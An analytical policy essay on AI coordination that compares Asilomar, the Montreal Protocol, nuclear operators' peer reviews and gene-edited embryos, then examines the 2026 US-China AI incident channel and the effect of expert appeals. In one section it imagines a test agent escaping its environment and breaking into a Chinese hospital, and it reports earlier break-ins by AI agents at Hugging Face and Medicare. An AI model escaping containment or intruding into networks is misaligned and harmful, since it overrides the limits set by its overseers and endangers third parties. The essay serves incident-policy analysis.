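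In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter appeared, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither toxic nor flammable. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). Two reactions follow:

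Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. Because the gases could last 40 to 150 years, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

Limiting CFCs required agreement among a few large chemical companies and their governments. The companies had a lot to lose. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts annual sales of CFC spray cans at 2.3 billion by 1968. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a danger to health, but for years it said the evidence was not strong enough. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont then cut back its search for substitutes, as further regulation began to seem unlikely.

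In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third. The following year the main American industry group endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that the US government would otherwise restrict American companies alone.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years. The treaty would take effect only when at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so no country risked cutting back almost alone. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with nonmembers. These clauses turned something close to a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because staying out became costly once enough others had joined.

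In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company could afford to, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements. Those were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the treaty helped to create them by guaranteeing a market. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

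Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 such measurements showed new emissions of a banned CFC. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Every UN member state has joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

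### Nuclear power companies

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout before Moscow had announced anything. By the end of September, governments had negotiated a convention requiring states to quickly notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect.

Companies and state bodies that ran reactors on both sides of the Cold War founded their own organization, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in May 1989. Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, led the effort. The operators agreed to send one another reports of faults and accidents and to open their plants to peer reviews. In a peer review, experienced staff from other operators spend a few weeks at a plant, watch how people work and give the managers a confidential report.

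WANO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on operators being embarrassed if their peers see a bad report. Its reviews were voluntary at first but eventually reached every commercial nuclear power station. The Japanese company TEPCO was a member when reactors at its Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and began to examine emergency planning more closely. The reviews are confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the reviews have improved safety. Soviet-designed plants also received new equipment and foreign money during the same years, which could explain much of the improvement.

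Nuclear plant operators had good reasons to help each other. Most sold electricity in separate territories, so they hardly competed, and an accident at one plant could turn voters against all of them. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum.

### Edited children

By 2015 scientists could change human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. A mistake could pass to later generations. In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to try this in patients. *Trust in Science* points out that events followed the same course as in the 1970s, with private discussions leading to a published appeal and then a large conference.

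In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". No body was responsible for checking compliance across borders, national laws varied, and anyone with a gene-editing laboratory and access to a fertility clinic could have gone ahead. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set similar conditions for developing superintelligence.

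In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about the project but had not made it public. Scientific bodies condemned the work almost unanimously. Chinese investigators said that he had forged ethical approval, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The scientists' norm had not prevented the births, but it was clear enough that nobody doubted He had broken it.

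### Do these conditions hold for AI?

| | Gene splicing | CFCs | Nuclear operators | Edited embryos | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | A small research community | A few large producers and their governments | Every reactor operator | Any capable laboratory and clinic | A few companies and, above all, two governments |
| Cost of waiting | Months of research | Sales, until replacements arrived | Very little | Little for most researchers | Possibly a lasting lead |
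| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | New chemicals | Better-run plants | Embryo screening, for most couples | Partial at best |
| Visible breaches | Mostly through publication | In the air | During visits | When someone announces a birth | Rarely, before release |
| Earlier harm | None known | Ozone loss | Chernobyl | None known until 2018 | Break-ins with limited damage |

Only a few companies train frontier models, about as few as dominated the CFC business, so the number of actors is not the main obstacle. But no single funder can discipline AI companies as the NIH disciplined biologists. Governments have some leverage through the supply of advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol let a country escape its trade ban by joining and making the same cuts as everyone else, but American chip controls offer China no comparable way out.

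A bigger difference is that waiting would cost AI companies more money. Berg's pause lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment, at a time when hardly anyone was making money from spliced genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how early cloning experiments raised hopes of profit as well as fears about safety. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by the following year laboratories were racing to clone valuable genes. AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are in a position much more like that of biologists in 1977 than in 1974.

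Weakened bacteria let biologists run nearly the same experiments with less danger. The air-gapped computers that 463 experts requested in October 2026 would similarly make tests of hacking skills safer. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, also borrowed from biology the idea of matching precautions to danger, although the company set its own levels. But containment does not slow progress. A developer that fears recursive self-improvement has no slower product that would earn the same money, whereas DuPont had new refrigerants to sell.

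Breaches were also easier to detect in the older cases, because scientists usually publish their work and CFCs leave traces that any country can measure. Secret work is harder to detect. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had started a weapons programme based on gene splicing even before the Asilomar meeting. The scientists' pause could neither stop nor reveal it. A frontier model that a company trains and uses only internally is about as hard for outsiders to see.

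Biologists paused their research without waiting for an accident, so coordination doesn't always require one. But they gave up little by pausing, whereas CFC producers and nuclear operators changed course only after the damage was clear. The AI break-ins of 2026 did much less harm than Chernobyl, but they may still be enough to get companies to share incident reports, which takes little effort and protects all of them from one another's mistakes.

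WANO is therefore a good precedent for incident reporting and outside evaluators, even though AI companies compete directly and have more secrets to protect. It is a poor precedent for limiting the pace of AI development, because it never asked anyone to build fewer reactors or build them more slowly. The Montreal Protocol is the best of the four for that purpose because it restricted production, but its success depended on profitable substitutes, measurable gases and trade penalties. AI so far has no equivalent of the substitutes or the measurable gases.

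### Was Asilomar a good model?

The Asilomar conference, whose name AI researchers borrowed for their 2017 principles, has had critics from the start. One complaint is about who attended. Cobb, a zoologist and historian at the University of Manchester, writes that Berg appears to have chosen most of the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed the research, had nobody there but sent a document, which Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said "most people just read and threw away". The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to letting the NIH regulate research that it paid for.

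The meeting also left out security. Baltimore told participants that gene splicing was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said they had not come to discuss it. One working group wanted to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers kept its proposal out of the final statement.

Participants also set aside ethical questions. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that participants had not considered where the research might lead, including the engineering of human beings.

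Defenders can answer some of this criticism by pointing to a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after the meeting. In 1980 its members confirmed that it covered gene splicing. But the treaty has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

Leaving ethics off the agenda probably made agreement possible. Researchers could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and relax the rules as they learned more. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with research on human fetuses, which Congress fought over for more than twenty years. That dispute was about moral beliefs, which no experiment could settle. Some of the omissions were temporary. In 1978 the government added lay members to the NIH's advisory committee, which later examined the ethics of gene therapy in public. Imperiale and Casadevall call the resulting guidelines "a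 remarkable success story" in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), although they think the original fears were greatly overstated.

The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to correct these faults. They brought together 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and members of indigenous organisations, and put biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Even so, campaigners and academics issued an open statement disputing the meeting's right to make any policy proposals, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

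Participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting produced 27 "entreaties" instead of one statement. Each needed only 30 supporters to be published, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was a loss. In 1975 scientists bound themselves, and the NIH could turn their promise into rules. The 2025 participants asked other people to act and promised nothing themselves, so regulators have no commitment to build on.

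The larger and more varied membership may be part of the reason, but the two meetings also served different purposes. In 1975 a pause was already in force, and scientists who wanted to resume their experiments had to agree on terms for lifting it. Nobody had stopped work before the 2025 meeting or the 2017 AI conference, so participants could disagree without losing anything.

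## Is there a working channel between Washington and Beijing on AI?

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November the channel was still only a promise, because neither government had said publicly who would answer a message or what kind of event should prompt one. The agreement followed three years of on-and-off official contact.

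### From California to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through such talks. The Chinese government also listed an AI dialogue among the meeting's results. Neither government gave a date or an agenda for the talks.

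American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round is publicly known.

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was a small concession by Beijing, since the United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022 and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to follow in May 2024. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check, but the agreement doesn't require much trust because it is hard to see what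 either would gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

Contact on AI then lapsed until President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that he and Xi discussed AI regulation there and agreed to launch talks between their governments, which would be the first on AI under Trump.

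Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments said they had agreed on stability, but Washington emphasized a list of deals and Beijing a doctrine for the whole relationship.

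Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese state media and commentators who believed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed up 28 countries as AI partners in July. They expected tighter American controls whatever the talks produced.

### Private talks during the gaps

Unofficial dialogues continued when the governments were not talking. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began one on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants included former officials and retired officers. In 2020 two of the dialogue's leaders, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published paired essays arguing that their countries should work together to reduce the dangers of military AI.

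The dialogue's most concrete product was a glossary of AI terms, published in 2024. Shared definitions matter because the governments have since agreed to tell each other about "incidents" without publicly defining the word.

AI companies also held their own talks with Chinese experts. In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met them in Geneva in July and October 2023 to discuss risks and safety research. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

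How much these dialogues contributed is unclear. The October meeting took place only weeks before the Woodside summit, but there is no good public evidence that one influenced the other. Experts who had discussed nuclear weapons for years may have helped bring about the pledge on them, though American diplomats had been asking for it openly. The dialogues clearly gave some people in each country a contact on the other side. Such contacts are useful preparation for an official channel, but a retired general cannot confirm that a runaway agent belongs to an American company or promise that his government will not retaliate.

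### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American negotiator on the incident channel, focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, which is reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

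| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of words | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
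| Military crisis memorandum | Absent from the reprint | Both militaries to conclude it as soon as possible |

The difference in name is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability, and the American text applies it only to "applicable emerging technologies". An official who did not want to report an embarrassing accident could argue that the model was not advanced enough to count, though the Chinese wording would make this harder to argue.

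Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the September talks as the first. More importantly, neither government made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what kind of notice each side would give, as Berkowitz points out.

The two leaders also spoke about AI differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports. That second remark seems tied to China's wish to buy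 American chips.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what the United States wanted from the dialogue. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he wanted "no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

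A week later, staffing and alert thresholds were still undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority over decisions as subjects for the talks. Bessent may have been describing an American agenda that Beijing had not accepted.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump they should prevent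 security risks and make sure AI "remains under human control", which could refer to civilian AI as easily as to weapons.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A gun that shoots down drones by itself would break the first rule but not the second.

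"Involved" is also a weak word. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in every decision, but has 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said China's armed forces wanted AI partly to make decisions faster than their opponents. The American armed forces are moving in a similar direction. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

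The Lima pledge covers only one decision, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more if it exists in the form Bessent described, but outsiders cannot yet tell what China thinks it agreed to.

Trump's remarks that week were mixed. In his APEC speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, as he had at the United Nations in September. But he also announced that he and Xi would adopt some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He gave no example of a guardrail. These statements are compatible if he objects to global bodies but not to a deal with China.

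It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Or officials may have met without publicity.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had trimmed the summit's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. Trade will take up much of the meeting, because the two sides have not completed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their tariff truce expires on 10 January. According to the Chinese account in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the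 leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan would be an obvious place to explain how the AI channel works.

### An AI agent in a Chinese hospital

To see what is missing, suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes through a flaw in the test environment. It looks for files that might help with its task and ends up inside the network of a large hospital in Chengdu.

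On Monday morning, the hospital's staff notice an unknown program copying files from the server that stores patients' scans. They disconnect the server and postpone operations. The traffic came through rented machines in Singapore, so the staff do not know who is behind it. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical systems one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and give most other network operators four hours. So officials in Beijing could hear about the break-in the same day.

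The company may still be unaware of the incident. OpenAI took about eight days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel seems designed for cases where the developer's government learns of an incident first, since Bessent described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. In this case the victim's government knows first, so the most useful message on Monday would be Beijing asking Washington whether the model is American. It is unclear from public documents whether the governments can use the channel to ask questions.

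On Thursday the company's engineers connect strange traffic to the test, stop the agent and look for somebody to tell. The September texts place no duty on companies. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but it counts a loss of control as one only if somebody dies or is injured. If no patient came to harm, the company's lawyers might argue that it had no duty to report, and worry that a report would be used against it in court.

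If the company's managers decide to call Washington anyway on Friday afternoon, they have to work out whom to call. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the Treasury won't necessarily run the American side, and a finance ministry is an odd place for a night desk that handles computer intrusions. The State Department already runs a centre where duty officers handle messages about missiles. EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the AI channel on either side.

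Whoever takes the call must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, and there is no public threshold for this. A threshold based on damage would be hard to apply, because on Friday nobody in Washington knows how much damage the agent did in Chengdu. A rule based on where the agent got in would be easier to use. If both sides agreed to report any unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other's hospitals, power stations, banks or government networks, a junior officer could apply the rule without waiting for an investigation or a minister's approval.

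There is no public deadline either. Bessent has talked of prompt warnings, which could mean an hour or a week. If an American official sends a message from Washington at 8 p.m. on Friday, it is 9 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so someone there would have to be working on the weekend to receive it.

Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message, which is the hardest part. The Americans can supply the times of the intrusion and the addresses of the machines in Singapore, which the hospital can check against its own records. But a spy agency that had broken in on purpose would have the same information. The company's instructions to its agent would be better evidence, but the Americans could forge them, and sharing them might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

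When the message arrives therefore matters a good deal. Suppose that officials in Beijing start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the break-in was an accident and an 80% chance that it was deliberate. They think that after a real accident Washington would volunteer a warning 60% of the time, and that after a deliberate attack it would volunteer a false one 10% of the time. An unprompted warning then raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 60%:

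0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

If Washington says it was an accident only after Beijing has complained, Beijing learns nothing, because an attacker would be just as likely as an innocent party to say so. The estimate therefore stays at 20%. If a company waits several days to inform its government, it may be too late for a warning to be believed.

Intelligence agencies could abuse the channel. If they learn that "it was a runaway agent" is an accepted excuse, they will use it more often. Suppose they sent a false warning after 30% of attacks instead of 10%. By the same calculation, an unprompted warning would then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 33%. Each side would want the other to back up a warning with a step it would rather avoid, such as letting experts question the company's engineers or stopping similar tests until the company has fixed the fault.

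Beijing must also decide how to reply, and again no public text describes what the recipient must do. It could confirm receipt, ask how to remove whatever the agent left behind, or demand the complete test records. To protect its secrets, the company would probably refuse to hand over the records, and its refusal would look like a cover-up. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Even a simple rule would help, such as requiring the recipient to confirm receipt within an hour and barring both governments from publicly blaming each other during the first two days.

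It is less clear who should report an incident if the agent runs on a Chinese model. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital without the developer or the Chinese government ever knowing. Washington would probably say that China should report the attack, and Beijing would probably disagree.

### Are the talks worth having?

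Supporters of the talks do not expect them to end the race. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, although he thinks distrust could hinder even those. One example might be a method for checking whether an agent can escape from a test environment. An American company loses little if its Chinese competitors contain their agents better, and it could be harmed if those agents escape.

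Liao similarly argues for discussing military accidents in detail. He says there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, so analysts valued it mainly for its working groups, which might stop disputes from growing.

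Sceptics can point to plenty of evidence. No known second meeting followed the 2024 talks in Geneva. Bessent speaks of shared risks but also says that the United States "must stay ahead", and that its best defence against Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", but OpenAI's models carried out the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare. Officials who believe that only Chinese models are dangerous will prepare to receive warnings through the channel but not to send them.

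Others worry that one side will exploit the talks. Either government could study alerts for clues about unreleased models, Beijing could ask for chips, or Washington could learn about Chinese models while tightening its controls. These are reasons to keep the incident channel narrow. A short message explaining which machines an agent has entered, that it has stopped, and how to remove it reveals far less than a discussion of how the company trains its models.

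Export controls on advanced chips constantly strain the channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. The rules took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

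American officials disagreed about how hard to press China. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits and said it was unwise to "insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

The meeting still went ahead, so the dispute over chips has not yet stopped the leaders from talking about AI safety. But China could suspend the AI dialogue if Washington tightened the chip rules again. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, after a single round the previous November.

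Beijing would have more to lose by cutting off the incident channel than it did by refusing calls about patrols and balloons, since those calls mattered more to Washington than to Beijing. The agents known to have broken out in 2026 came from American companies, and if the next one gets into a Chinese hospital, China will need the warning.

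## Do appeals change what leaders do?

It is hard to show that an appeal changed what a leader did. The scientists who met in Venice may have helped create the AI incident channel, for example, but the break-ins of 2026 could explain it without them. Scientists tend to write after a frightening event, and the event also moves leaders directly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 months in every 100 contain a scare. Scientists publish an appeal in eight of those months and in nine of the 90 quiet ones. Leaders act in half of the scare months and 5% of the quiet months, whether or not scientists have published an appeal. Leaders would act in about 26% of the months with an appeal and 6% of the months without one, so appeals would seem to quadruple the chance of action even though they had no effect. Comparing scare months only with each other would avoid this error, but real scares are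 too rare and too different from one another for that.

The record also favours successes. Einstein's letter is famous because the bomb followed, but nobody keeps a list of the letters that presidents' staff threw away. The people who took part often write the history, too. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* is an account by three participants in the 1980s contacts. They know details that no outsider could, but they have reason to remember their own meetings as important.

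### What scholars have found

Haas (1992) set out the main theory on this subject in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share a diagnosis of a problem, standards for judging evidence and a view of what governments should do. Leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests require, so they turn to such experts, who can then shape the state's goals. A network might produce a public letter, but Haas was more interested in members who advise ministers or take government jobs.

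Haas also set a demanding standard of proof. A researcher should identify the network's members and their beliefs, trace their dealings with decision-makers, and then ask what else the leaders might have done and why. In his study of CFCs, he credited atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials with identifying the threat and helping to choose the policy. DuPont's hope of selling replacements is a rival explanation for part of that outcome. Cross (2013) found in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research examined single cases and focused narrowly on scientists. A single case can show how advice reached a minister, but it gives little evidence of how often experts fail.

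*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), from the same special issue, examines how American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on experts' theories and models. Adler followed these ideas from seminars and books around 1960 into the American government and then to Moscow, up to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The experts belonged to several factions that disagreed about much else, which suggests that a network doesn't have to be united to have influence. Leaders are in a similar position with AI that improves itself, since nobody has seen where that leads.

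In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to study Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces under several leaders. He concluded that scientists and other activists did influence policy, and that the Soviet system affected how. Outsiders had trouble reaching the leader, but once they had persuaded him, few people could stop him. When the system opened up in the late 1980s, outsiders gained access more easily, but so did their opponents. According to notes of a 1994 interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the archives contained less than he had hoped, so some of his case depends on participants' memories.

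Sceptics give more weight to power and domestic politics. Adler contrasts his account with structural realism, the theory that states act mainly according to how much power they and their rivals have. On that view, experts supply arguments for what leaders already have reason to do. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) describes a popular conservative account that credits President Ronald Reagan's hard line with the collapse of the Soviet empire. Sceptics can point to the timing of the military build-up and to the weak Soviet economy, which gave any Soviet leader a reason to want a cheaper arms race.

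The best test of an appeal's effect is whether leaders did something that those pressures alone would not predict. On 6 August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests, which Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls his first initiative to end the nuclear arms race. The following July, his government let a private team of American scientists install seismic instruments near its main test site. A weak economy might explain the halt, but not the decision to admit private American scientists. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) describes a likelier cause, a group of three physicists and a historian who "had the ear" of Gorbachev and sought American partners. Von Hippel was one of those partners. The scientists changed Soviet policy for a while, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

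Even when experts start such cooperation, keeping it going may depend on politics. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis, examines how networks of scientists helped create American–Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s. Many of these programmes later faltered, which other scholars have often blamed on high-level politics and changing national interests.

### What did the pause letter's signatories expect?

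The clearest evidence about an AI appeal comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was not peer-reviewed. The students sent 143 emails to early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others wanted to get regulators' attention or alert the public. Alan Winfield thought regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner believed companies had probably slowed down a little, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

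If the signatories were seeking attention, the letter succeeded more than the lack of a pause suggests. But the students did most of the interviews in late April and early May, when it was already clear that no leading company had paused, so some people may have revised their memories of what they had hoped for. The sample also leaves out experts who refused to sign, and about three-quarters of those contacted did not reply. Even so, the answers give reason not to read a long list of names as agreement with the text. A leader who knew how loosely the signatories agreed might reasonably discount the list.

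### Did public opinion move?

In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked about 1,000 Americans one of three randomly assigned questions about a six-month pause. Support for a pause was 57% when the question did not mention the letter, 61% when it described the letter, and 60% when it also gave critics' arguments. With roughly 330 people per version, chance could easily produce gaps this small. Many respondents had presumably already heard of the letter, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of its earlier publicity.

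The statement on extinction risk came out at the end of May 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 17% of Britons then named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, up from 7% in February 2022. ChatGPT was released between the two polls, so the increase can't be attributed to the statement alone. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled Americans on 2 and 3 June and found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It had no poll from before publication for comparison, so these figures measure approval of the statement but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

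Fear of extinction did not keep rising in the United States either. According to YouGov (2023), 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race, and 43% were in November. According to YouGov (2025), the figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. That rise came before the Red Lines campaign and the Statement on Superintelligence.

The appeals of 2026 did not visibly change opinion about speed either, because most Americans already agreed with them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share who held that view in February at 63%. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64% after the break-ins and Amodei's first essay. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small change. But Quinnipiac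 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used the same question in March and September, also found little change in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good.

This kind of agreement puts limited pressure on a president. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. That poll ended in early June, before the break-ins became public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but also to develop it faster than China, so a leader could cite this finding to support either policy.

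Warnings can change minds in controlled or face-to-face settings. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines warning of AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about it and no less concerned about present harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after an event about a book predicting extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports that their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while no self-described expert raised theirs. The audience chose to come, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

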